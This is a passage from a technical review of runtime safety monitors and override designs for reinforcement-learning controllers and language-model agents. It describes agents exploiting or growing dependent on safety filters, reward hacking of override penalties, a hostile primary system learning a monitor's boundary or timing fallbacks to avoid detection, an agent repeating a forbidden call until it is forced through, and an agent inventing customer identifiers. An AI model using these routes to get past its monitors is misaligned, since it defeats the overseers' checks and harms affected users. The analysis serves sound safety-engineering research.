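| Editing, set written in advance | No | 0.96 | 0.23 | 288 | 127 |
| Editing, set written in advance | Yes | 0.93 | 0.80 | 199 | 153 |
| Switching, set written in advance | No | 0.85 | 0.83 | 242 | 155 |
| Switching, set written in advance | Yes | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
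| Editing, simulated trajectory | No | 0.96 | 0.19 | 290 | 115 |
| Editing, simulated trajectory | Yes | 0.95 | 0.77 | 205 | 156 |
| Switching, simulated trajectory | No | 0.92 | 0.34 | 137 | 148 |
| Switching, simulated trajectory | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 | 108 | 148 |

The first row clearly shows dependence, and it also looks like exploitation. With the filter on, episodes lasted 327 seconds on average, and the filter edited the thrust in 288 of those seconds. A craft travelling at the speed limit all the way in from 125 m would need about 310 seconds. Agents trained without a filter, but with a penalty for speeding, took more than twice as long. The agents in the first row had probably learned to push hard towards the target and let the filter set the speed.

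The agents in the third row still needed the filter to stay safe, even though their success rate barely fell when it was off. Success measures only whether the craft docks slowly enough at the end, and on the way these agents broke a limit in 155 of 230 seconds. The filter may not have caused these violations. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke limits about half the time, since nothing in their reward discouraged speeding.

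### Does switching really prevent dependence?

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a switching filter with a set written in advance is best for training. They argue that it leaves the agent more room to explore because it acts only at the last moment. The fourth row supports them, since this filter made one override per episode and the matching editing filter made 199. There are several reasons to doubt that the type of override explains this difference.

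First, the editing filter overrides good agents too. Agents that trained without a filter, but with a penalty for speeding, broke a limit only about once per episode when they flew alone. The editing filter still overrode these agents 135 times per episode when it was turned on, while the switching filter overrode comparable agents once. Editing filters of this kind start to act before the limit, so an agent with no dependence would probably have received most of the 199 overrides too. Better evidence of dependence is that the agents with 199 overrides committed 153 violations per episode once the filter was off.

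The speeding penalty also seems to have been much larger in practice than the override penalty. Each override deducted 0.001 points and each second over the speed limit deducted at least 0.1, while a safe docking earned about 2.3. The agents with the switching filter that trained without an override penalty scored −22.5 on average in tests that counted every penalty. Their 242 overrides account for only 0.24 points of that, so the craft must have been slightly over the limit during most of them. If training with an override penalty also penalized speeding, as the study's list of rewards implies, an agent that relied on this filter would have lost more than 20 points per episode.

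An agent with the editing filter could avoid losing points for speeding and still leave much of the braking to the filter. It lost only 0.2 points for 199 edits, so it had little reason to change. The simulated-trajectory results fit this explanation. In two dimensions, switching to a simulated backup kept the craft within the limit, so the agents lost few points for overrides and stayed dependent even with the penalty. In three dimensions, the same type of filter let the craft exceed the limit, and agents trained with the penalty almost never triggered it. Their success was 0.89 with the filter and 0.92 without. The size of the penalty may have mattered more than the type of override, but Hamilton and colleagues did not vary it and left that question to future work.

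It is also unclear whether the best filter had a real fallback. The matching filter in the earlier comparison by Dunlap and colleagues had none, because it only held the craft at the speed limit. The 880-agent study shares authors with that comparison but does not define its fallback. Without a penalty, the average change to the agent's action was 0.94 for the best filter, 0.91 for the matching editing filter, and 2.19 for switching with a simulated backup. These sizes suggest, but do not prove, that the best filter corrected actions only as far as the boundary. The simulated backup is closer to a fallback in the usual sense, and agents trained with it and without a penalty became strongly dependent.

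Chance also has a large effect on the results. Agents trained without a filter should perform about equally in all four groups when they fly alone, but the groups' average success ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 without a penalty and from 0.68 to 0.93 with one. A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two filters could therefore come from chance. The fall from 0.96 to 0.23 is more reliable, because both figures come from the same agents, with the filter on and off.

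The other tasks show less dependence. In three-dimensional docking without a penalty, success fell from 0.60 to 0.55 for switching and from 0.68 to 0.54 for editing, both with a set written in advance. With a penalty, success hardly changed for either method. On the pendulum, PPO agents that trained with the filter and learned from their own proposals never triggered it in the tests and balanced equally well without it. The pendulum task rewards staying upright, which is also what safety requires. SAC agents almost never docked under any arrangement, so their docking results are weak evidence about dependence.

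In three-dimensional docking, the filter that edited actions using a simulated trajectory was unusable because it overrode the agent at every step. Agents trained without this filter docked in 80% of episodes when it was off and in 3% when it was on.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

Krasowski and colleagues better isolated the effect of the override, because every method in their benchmark used the same safe set. They trained agents to stabilise a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. They compared action replacement, action projection (a minimal edit) and action masking, which lets the agent choose only from verified actions.

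Replacement earned the highest average reward on the quadrotor and needed the fewest overrides. However, the main comparison replaced each rejected proposal with a random verified action. Choosing at random helps the agent learn by showing it many different safe actions, but it would be a poor fallback on an aircraft.

An appendix also reports results for a real failsafe controller. The table gives the average reward and the share of steps overridden on the quadrotor for the three algorithms with continuous actions. Rewards closer to zero are better, and agents without a filter scored between −0.86 and −0.90.

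| Algorithm | Edit, no penalty | Failsafe, no penalty | Edit, penalty | Failsafe, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.31, 47% | −0.27, 27% | −0.33, 44% | −0.31, 8% |
| TD3 | −0.25, 26% | −0.26, 5% | −0.22, 26% | −0.20, 5% |
| SAC | −0.20, 52% | −0.21, 17% | −0.19, 49% | −0.17, 4% |

Rewards were nearly the same for both designs, but the edit intervened far more often, partly because it leaves the system at the boundary of the safe set, where the monitor is likely to reject the next proposal too. A failsafe controller moves the system back inside the set. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the editing filter with very few acceptable actions, and small numerical errors then sometimes made the optimisation impossible to solve. They recommend against editing by projection unless the designer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive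 controller.

The higher override rate does not show that the edited agents were more dependent, because these tests never measured what the agents would do with the filter off.

Both studies tested recording the executed action as if the agent had proposed it. This worked badly with PPO, which assumes its training data come from its own proposals. In the docking study, PPO agents trained this way with a set written in advance never docked. On the pendulum, they lasted 65 of 200 steps without the filter, while other agents lasted all 200. In the benchmark, the filter edited 68% of such an agent's actions on the quadrotor. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this method only for algorithms that can learn from actions other than their own.

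### Many proposals, one result

A minimal edit turns many different proposals into the same action. In the original vehicle example, the acceptable accelerations run from −5 to −2.34 m/s². Proposals of −2, 0 and +2 all lead to braking at 2.34 m/s², so they produce the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and analyse how it interferes with learning.

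With more than one control input, the edit usually hides only part of the proposal. Suppose a robot may move east at no more than 1 m/s. If it proposes 2 m/s north and either 2 or 5 m/s east, the edited action is 2 m/s north and 1 m/s east in both cases. The edit leaves the northward speed unchanged, so the agent can still learn from varying it. Where two constraints meet at a corner, the edit turns every proposal in a wedge into the same action, and the agent can learn even less.

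The edit formula for a single constraint shows the loss exactly. If the proposal *a* changes slightly, the executed action *u* changes by that amount multiplied by the matrix

∂*u*/∂*a* = *I* − *pp*ᵀ/‖*p*‖²,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *p* is the direction in which the edit corrects the proposal. Multiplying this matrix by *p* gives zero. A small change to a rejected proposal in that direction therefore has no effect at all. For the vehicle, which has only one control input, the whole expression is zero.

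How much this matters depends on how developers include the filter in training. They can treat it as part of the environment. Many algorithms then train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward each proposal will bring. A perfect critic would give every aliased proposal the same value, so the agent would have no reason to move towards the acceptable actions. Real critics make errors, which can accidentally push the agent towards those actions.

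Alternatively, developers can build the filter into the agent as its last layer and calculate each update through it. Each update then directly reflects how the filter changes the agent's actions. But the calculation also includes the matrix above, so the agent loses the information however good its critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both approaches on a pendulum, a quadrotor, building energy management and navigation around obstacles. With TD3, which always proposes the same action in a given state, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on three of the tasks and about as well on the pendulum. Several runs with the built-in filter never converged. For A2C, which chooses its proposals partly at random, they prove that the two approaches produce identical updates, and their test results were consistent with this.

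Aliasing helps to explain dependence. As long as the filter is on, an agent that brakes by itself earns the same reward as one that proposes to accelerate and has its action edited, so training does not favour braking by itself.

A fallback causes even more aliasing, because every rejected proposal leads to the same action. But it also creates a jump at the boundary. A proposal to brake at 2.4 m/s² goes ahead, while a proposal to brake at 2.3 m/s² triggers full braking at 5 m/s². An agent rewarded for speed does better by staying on the acceptable side, provided it tries enough proposals to discover the difference. With an edit, it gains nothing by doing so. A fallback that performs the task badly may therefore discourage dependence by itself. The failsafe controller's low override rates in the benchmark fit this idea, but the effect is not reliable, because agents in the docking study became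 dependent on a simulated backup.

### Penalties for overrides

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor overrides the agent. A fixed penalty separates accepted proposals from rejected ones but is the same for every rejected proposal. A penalty that grows with the size of the edit also shows the agent which way to change its proposals. If the penalty equals the squared change to the action, it is 18.8 points for the vehicle's proposal of +2, 5.5 for a proposal of 0, and only 0.1 for −2.

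Markgraf and colleagues found that this penalty significantly improved A2C's results on the pendulum and quadrotor and slightly improved them on energy management. Results got slightly worse on the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles. On the pendulum, a large penalty could make performance much worse when the filter was part of the environment.

For agents with a built-in filter, a penalty on the reward doesn't restore the lost information. One existing remedy adds the size of the edit directly to the training loss, but this can pull proposals only as far as the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues instead train an extra critic to predict future penalties, which can move proposals further inside. With TD3, the better of these two remedies always matched or beat the penalised agents that treated the filter as part of the environment, but it took 3 to 12 times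 as much computing time.

Penalties can also work with a fallback. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose both a control action and how long to hold it before deciding again. Longer holds earned more reward. If the monitor predicted that the system would tilt or drift too far, a precomputed controller took over for the shortest interval. The agent lost 100 points for each override and could earn at most 18 from everything else in a step.

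By the end of training, SAC agents triggered no overrides on a pendulum, a cart with a pole or a planar quadrotor, so removing the monitor would have changed nothing in those test runs. But this result holds only for the conditions tested. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass in the cart system by 30%, an agent trained with another algorithm, DQN, triggered the fallback in 13.9% of steps, although it had almost never done so at the normal mass.

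PPO failed on the pendulum with the same penalty. Its agents either always used the shortest interval or kept triggering the fallback. Haroon and colleagues explain that algorithms that store and reuse old experience learn more easily from large, rare penalties. In the docking study, however, SAC failed and PPO learned, so neither algorithm is a safe choice in general.

A penalty also cannot help an agent that has no acceptable way to do its task. When Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's interval at about 0.4 seconds and let the agent choose only the control action, the fallback acted in 80.6% of steps. Even their precomputed controller could not keep the pendulum upright at that interval, so the agent probably had little choice but to rely on the fallback.

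A penalty cannot replace the override either. In another test, Haroon and colleagues removed the fallback and penalized a DQN agent for predicted violations, adjusting the size of the penalty during training. On the quadrotor, even the best saved version of these agents had a violation rate of up to 35%.

In the docking study, training without any filter and penalising actual violations worked best overall. That is possible in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. When the agent had to stay safe during training, penalising overrides was the best choice.

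All these penalties teach the agent to avoid rejection, which amounts to acting safely only if the monitor is right. A penalty for overrides does not discourage unsafe actions that the monitor accepts, and may steer the agent towards them. Krasowski and colleagues warn that penalties could fail through reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

### A primary system that works against the monitor

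None of these studies trained an agent to pursue a goal that its monitor was supposed to prevent. AI control experiments do this with language models, but the claim that physical controllers can exploit overrides is supported mostly by argument.

If the monitor's model is correct and the primary system knows exactly which actions the monitor accepts, the primary system could have proposed any edited action directly, because the monitor accepts every edited action. The same is usually true of the fallback's action, which keeps the system in the safe set and so would pass the monitor's test. The primary system can therefore produce the same physical behaviour under either design, with or without triggering overrides.

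The choice between an edit and a fallback matters more when the primary system does not know where the boundary lies, because an edit then finds an allowed action for it. Suppose the robot limited to 1 m/s eastward is trying to block a doorway to the north-east. It proposes 5 m/s east and 2 m/s north, and the monitor executes 1 m/s east and 2 m/s north. The edit removes the excess speed but keeps the rest of the plan, so the robot still moves towards the doorway. It also shows the primary system exactly what the monitor will allow.

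A fallback that stops the robot discards the whole proposal, including the harmful part that the monitor had no rule against. It also reveals less, because the primary system learns only that its proposal was unacceptable. But this protection is temporary, because both monitors will accept the next proposal if it is 1 m/s east and 2 m/s north.

When the model is wrong, as with the vehicle with weak brakes, a fallback preserves some of the safety margin only if a proposal triggers it. A primary system that knows the boundary can avoid triggering it.

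A fallback can also be exploited, because the primary system chooses when to trigger it. If a driverless car's fallback is to stop, a primary system that aims to hold up traffic can drive normally until the car reaches a narrow junction and then propose an unacceptable action. If the fallback only stops the car, the primary system gains little, since it could have proposed braking itself. It gains more if the fallback has powers it lacks, such as braking harder than the normal limit, closing a road lane or calling for a remote operator, because it can then use those powers indirectly. The stop is also recorded as a safety intervention, which may make it look less suspicious.

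A latch prevents the primary system from triggering the fallback again and again, but it also means a single bad proposal can put the machine out of service for a long time. If a person has to release the latch, repeated triggers across a fleet can overwhelm the staff, much as ordinary requests for confirmation did during the San Francisco power cut. Designers can reduce the problem by treating a bad place to stop as unsafe in itself. The monitor would then let the car enter a junction only if the car could still clear it under the fallback.

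No override can help with actions that the monitor accepts. A delivery robot can obey every speed limit, avoid every obstacle and still take a parcel to the wrong address. A series of acceptable steps can also lead to a result that nobody wanted if the safety rules do not cover it. The designer has to add the missing rule or have something other than a one-step check judge the whole sequence.

This also limits what override records can show. An agent that depends on overrides leaves many rejected proposals in the log, but a hostile agent that knows the boundary may leave none, so the log may not distinguish it from a well-behaved one.

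## Overriding language-model agents and chat models

The monitor in the vehicle example can calculate a stopping distance because physics limits what the vehicle can do next. No such equation exists for a language-model agent, which acts by calling tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Whether a call is acceptable often depends on what happened earlier in the conversation. Looking up an order is fine once the customer has confirmed their identity, but before that it could disclose private details to a stranger.

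The safe set is rarely known. Reinforcement-learning shields require a model of how actions affect safety, and Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that the environments of language-model agents don't provide one. Some relevant facts also become known only after a plan has been checked. In their example, a care robot's plan to visit three rooms can pass every advance check before the robot learns that one room is closed for a clinical procedure.

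The monitor is often fallible too. One common design asks a second language model to judge each action against a written policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer asked to return a camera. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking who the customer was, and DynaGuard, the judging model, allowed it.

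The other common design checks actions against rules in a formal language. The check itself is reliable, but the rules may not match the policy's meaning, especially if a language model translated them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

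### Four responses to a rejected call

Suppose a customer who paid by credit card wants the refund sent to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account, so the monitor rejects the agent's refund call. It can respond in four ways:

| Response | What happens next | Who chooses the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The call does not run, and the agent usually gets an error message | The same agent |
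| Substitute | A compliant call runs instead, such as a refund to the credit card | The monitor, or the agent within limits set by the monitor |
| Replan | The agent looks for another route to the customer's goal | The same agent, perhaps guided by a plan that has passed a check |
| Hand over | Another model takes over the conversation | The other model |

Handing over corresponds to a fallback. Substitution is closest to a minimal edit, although there is no agreed measure of distance between tool calls. Blocking and replanning have no close equivalent in the earlier examples, because they return the decision to the system whose proposal the monitor just rejected. A customer-service agent usually has time for this, unlike an aircraft diving at the ground.

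Blocking can also cause harm. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight. A useful test of an override therefore has to count both the bad calls the monitor stops and the tasks the agent finishes without breaking a rule.

### Blocking and asking again

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured both. They used τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database. Their 50 airline and 115 retail tasks come with written policies. They ran each task three times with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

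In the simplest arrangement, every tool call ran immediately. In the other two, the model planned a step, proposed an action, and then judged that action as a verifier. A rejected proposal went back to the agent with a criticism, and the agent could try up to three times. One verifier used general checks, while the other also had the policy rules in its prompt. The same model played all the roles, so the verifier may have shared the agent's misunderstandings.

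With GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the verifier stopped 94.1% of non-compliant calls before they ran. Yet the share of tasks completed without a violation stayed below 5% in all but one setting. The figures are percentages of all tasks:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, general verifier | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
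| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |

Without a verifier, the agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks safely, so these results don't show that blocking ruined tasks they would otherwise have completed safely. The verifiers also changed the overall completion rate by no more than 3.4 percentage points. The agents were already weak and unsafe, and blocking did little to improve them.

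Most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved invented identifiers. In one episode without a verifier, a customer who was reluctant to share personal information asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the database accepted it, and the agent completed the task. An audit found invented identifiers or similar faults in 93.7% of the model's retail episodes. The 94.1% figure probably leaves out most of these, because the verifiers intervened in only about half of the retail episodes they monitored.

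Sah and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to recover from a rejection, but judging by their figures, the rejection seems to be only part of the problem. Agents succeeded in 18.7% of episodes with a verifier rejection but no tool error, 21.3% of episodes with neither, and 7.7% of episodes with both. These rates include unsafe successes. The starkest result, that GPT-OSS-20B never recovered from a safety rejection on the retail tasks, is based on three cases.

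Allowing more turns did not help much either. In a separate set of retail runs, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's completion rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further improvement. Episodes also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), an increase the paper's title calls the "verifier tax". Some of the extra tokens went to the planning step, which the simplest arrangement did not have.

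After three rejections in a row, the system executed the agent's last proposal anyway, much as McQuinn and colleagues' satellite filter did when its optimisation failed. This made little difference here, because only 28 episodes reached the limit and only one of them ended in success. But an agent could deliberately get a forbidden call through by repeating it.

Sah and colleagues propose a stricter check that would reject any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result. The check wouldn't need a language model's judgement, but they haven't tested it. Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding of high interception but low safe completion comes from this one study and needs independent replication. It may not hold for larger models.

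### Substituting a compliant call

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, replaces the verifier's judgement with formal rules about the order of calls. Under one rule, the agent may look up an order only if it has already identified the customer by email and the order exists and belongs to that customer. Agent-C keeps a record of every call and its result. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then checks whether some continuation would still satisfy every rule.

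This resembles the safe set, which also requires that an acceptable continuation exist. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Opening a file is acceptable because the agent can close it later, but ending the session with the file still open is not. The solver shows only that the rules allow a continuation, not that the tools will work or that the model will find the right calls.

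If the proposed call fails the check, Agent-C makes the model generate another one and reduces the chance of the same violation. It can rewind an open-weight model to the start of the call. Companies that offer their models only over the internet don't expose all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. If no compliant call appears within a set number of attempts, Agent-C issues an error message that changes nothing in the database, which is safer than running the last proposed call.

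Kamath and colleagues describe the aim as finding a compliant call to which the model assigns nearly as high a probability as its first choice. Using the model's own probabilities in place of a distance measure is convenient, but it means that the untrusted system's output determines what counts as a close substitute. The result also need not look like a small edit. In the PayPal case, the agent refused the request and passed the customer to a human instead of refunding the credit card.

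On the τ-bench tasks, Agent-C raised policy compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both models from 2025. The share of tasks completed while following the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In another 34 scenarios, simulated users tried to get the agent to break the rules, and none succeeded against Agent-C.

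The 100% is less surprising than it looks, because Agent-C provably never runs a call that its rules forbid. If a rule is missing or wrong, that guarantee doesn't help. The change in completed tasks is more informative, and it was largest for weaker models. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, the share completed in compliance was:

- 25.5% with no guardrail
- 9.6% with DynaGuard, which used a language model to judge calls and blocked those it rejected
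- 37.4% with AgentSpec, which used formal rules to block calls
- 53.3% with Agent-C

The agent did much better with no monitor than with DynaGuard, which shows how much a fallible monitor can hurt performance. The gap between AgentSpec and Agent-C suggests that substitution works better than blocking, but the two systems also had different monitors. AgentSpec's rules cannot express everything that Agent-C's can, and open-weight models using AgentSpec were only 82.3% compliant on average. To isolate the effect of the override, an experiment would use Agent-C's rules in both cases and change only what happens after a rejection.

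### Recovering with a verified plan

An agent can also prepare for a rejection before it starts. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) presents a system that makes the agent write a plan and checks the plan before any tool runs. The plan is a flowchart, written in a small programming language, that specifies which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation. Among other rules, the airline's policy requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights, and allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The agent's first plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if it is recent enough. Dafny, a program verifier, rejects this plan because one path cancels the reservation without checking for flights already taken. The agent then repairs the plan, with up to eight retries. Dafny also confirms that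 every tool will get valid inputs and that the plan cannot reach a dead end.

The agent doesn't have to follow the plan, and some plans never pass every check. A separate monitor therefore checks each call as it happens and blocks any that would break a rule. After a block, the agent sees the rest of the plan, without the branches that no longer apply, and can use it to find another route. For high-stakes work, a stricter mode permits only the steps in the plan.

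Soteria's plan can come from an untrusted source because a checker tests it, as with the simulated fallback trajectories described earlier. However, Soteria leaves the same untrusted agent in charge and gives it better directions, while a fallback controller takes over after a rejection.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline, 114 retail and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files and documents. Soteria had no violations, and it raised the share of tasks completed without one by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative for each model and benchmark. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, from 46.5% to 90.4%.

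They also added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: completed safely / no violations | Gemini 3 Flash: completed safely / no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 44% / 74% | 32% / 54% |
| With plan verification | 46% / 80% | 32% / 56% |
| With reusable sub-plans | 50% / 80% | 38% / 58% |
| With the monitor that blocks calls | 60% / 100% | 62% / 100% |

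Before He and colleagues added the monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the tasks but broke a rule in many of them. With the monitor, it still completed 62% and broke no rules. Blocking did not leave the agent stuck, although it often seemed to in the Verifier Tax study.

The plan could plausibly explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because no configuration used the monitor without a plan. The models were also stronger. Even with no guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 safely completed 52% of the airline tasks, while neither of the small models in Sah and colleagues' study reached 1%.

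Soteria's perfect compliance depends on its rules, just as Agent-C's does. Writing and checking the rules took a few hours for each benchmark, and He and colleagues corrected some and added others while auditing the results. A company using the system for the first time would have to find such mistakes while running it.

Soteria also reduced task completion on the longer jobs. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the same model without a guardrail, because it wrote a new plan after each customer message. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria was cheaper for all four models.

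### Handing over to a less capable model

Chat models provide a large-scale example of a handover. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model with the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations, while Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5 and the user got a notice.

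Anthropic trusts Opus with the flagged requests largely because Opus is less capable and so can give a malicious user less help, whereas engineers trust a braking rule because they have verified it. Opus also has its own safeguards and may refuse. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is still much better for a legitimate user than a refusal.

At launch, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not a false-rejection rate. The rate also varied widely between users. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist would have met the fallback constantly, while most programmers rarely saw it.

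In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting the rules for what it should flag, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Flagged requests were still handed over to a fallback model, so the whole improvement came from a more precise monitor. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no rate for the harmful ones that get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, which makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

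Anthropic currently chooses the fallback model according to the danger. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, says that biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own monitor, which also sends some hacking requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic therefore trusts Opus 5 as a fallback for biology but not for hacking. Opus 5 blocks attempts to extract its internal reasoning, with no fallback.

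After a handover, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. This prevents repeated switching between the models, since the flagged request is still part of the conversation and may trigger the classifier again as soon as Fable returns. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can also cause a handover.

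A classifier sometimes triggers after Fable has written part of its answer. With automatic fallback, the user keeps that part and Opus continues from where Fable stopped (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). The fallback therefore starts from whatever the primary system has already done, much as a braking controller starts from the vehicle's current speed. If several agents work on one job, only the flagged agent moves to Opus.

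The same monitor can trigger a handover in one product and a block in another. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Software that uses Fable through Anthropic's programming interface gets only a refusal unless its developers have set up a fallback. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers have to include the fallback in every request and can easily omit it from features such as a retry button.

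All these safeguards target misuse by users, not a hostile model. Anthropic gives vetted partners the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, which makes sense only if the main concern is who is asking. The low fallback rate is therefore little evidence of how well the design would contain a model that tried to evade its monitor. AI control experiments test safeguards against models that may be deliberately harmful. In these experiments, having a trusted model repair suspicious work has generally preserved more usefulness than handing it the whole task, but has generally been less safe.

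### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building the systems that train them. The original system card (the document describing a model's tests and safeguards), quoted the next day by the software developer Willison (2026), said that Fable would still answer these requests itself rather than hand over to another model. Anthropic would make Fable less effective by changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity with steering vectors, or fine-tuning a small number of weights, and users would not see the intervention.

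The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or admit that it won't. Anthropic soon reversed the decision and told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", which Willison (2026) quoted on 11 June.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated the same day, describes a visible fallback to an Opus model. The safeguard's stated purpose was still to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without similar protections. Anthropic also still argued that relying on its terms of service alone would favour those most willing to break them. The two versions are useful to compare because the company kept the restriction and replaced the override.

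The hidden safeguard was closer to an edit than to a fallback, because the same model remained in use and only its output changed. But the edit was not minimal, because it was meant to make the model's help less effective while keeping its appearance the same.

The difference matters most when the classifier is wrong. For example, it might flag a student's harmless question about training a small model. With the visible fallback, the student sees that Opus answered, and can rephrase the question, report the mistake or go elsewhere. If the safeguard is hidden, the student gets a poor answer and may conclude that the idea was bad. A low overall rate is little reassurance to users working on related problems, because they could not tell whether they were among the 0.03%.

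Hidden overrides also damage the evidence engineers need. Someone measuring Fable's skill at such tasks would have recorded the weakened answers as Fable's own. With the visible fallback, the API records which model answered. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so it can narrow its classifiers, but users can't report an override they don't know about.

One advantage of hiding the fallback is that someone deliberately breaking the rules might work with bad advice for some time, instead of learning that the classifier flagged their request and rewording it. Anthropic gave up that advantage, and its help page now lists a narrow set of frontier-development tasks among the requests that visibly fall back. Opus 5.5 has a similar classifier, which sends such requests to Opus 5 and notifies the user.

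## Combining the two designs and testing the result

A monitor can combine minimal edits with a fallback by allowing an edit only if the fallback could still recover afterwards. It can then execute the fallback when no acceptable edit exists.

### One decision, step by step

The vehicle is now 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the primary system again proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The brakes can deliver 5 m/s², but the fallback uses only 4 m/s² and keeps the rest in reserve, so the vehicle needs *v*²/8 metres to stop from speed *v*.

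1. The monitor predicts the result of the proposal. After one second the vehicle would be 39 m from the wall at 22 m/s.
2. It predicts what the fallback could do from there. Stopping would take 60.5 m, so the monitor rejects the proposal.
3. It looks for the acceleration *u* closest to +2 that still lets the fallback stop in time. The condition is 40 − *u*/2 ≥ (20 + *u*)²/8, and the answer is −1.9 m/s².
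4. It brakes at 1.9 m/s² for one second and stores a recovery plan, which is to brake at 4 m/s² for the following 4.5 seconds.
5. One second later, it repeats the calculation. If it finds no acceptable action, or the calculation takes too long, it carries out the stored plan.

After that second, the vehicle is moving at 18.1 m/s and is 40.95 m from the wall, exactly the distance the fallback needs to stop the vehicle. If the primary system keeps proposing to accelerate, every later edit is the same as the fallback's action.

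The stored plan matters most when the optimisation fails. In that case, McQuinn and colleagues' satellite filter passed the primary system's action through. Hobbs and colleagues instead recommend having a fallback ready for when an editing filter finds no solution.

### Backup barrier functions

Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, explain how to build a barrier function from a fallback. Let *φ*(*τ*, *s*) be the state that the model predicts *τ* seconds after the fallback takes over in state *s*. Let *c* measure how far a state is from breaking a rule, and let *b* be non-negative inside the backup set, where the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. The backup barrier function is

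*h*(*s*) = the smaller of *b*(*φ*(*T*, *s*)) and the lowest value of *c*(*φ*(*τ*, *s*)) for *τ* from 0 to *T*.

This function is non-negative exactly where the fallback obeys the rules for *T* seconds and ends in the backup set. For a vehicle whose fallback is full braking, Chen and colleagues get the stopping-distance function used in the earlier examples, which is *d* − *v*²/10 when the brakes decelerate the vehicle at 5 m/s².

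The monitor then finds the action closest to the AI's proposal among those that satisfy the barrier condition at every point along the fallback's predicted path. In practice, it checks only a finite number of points.

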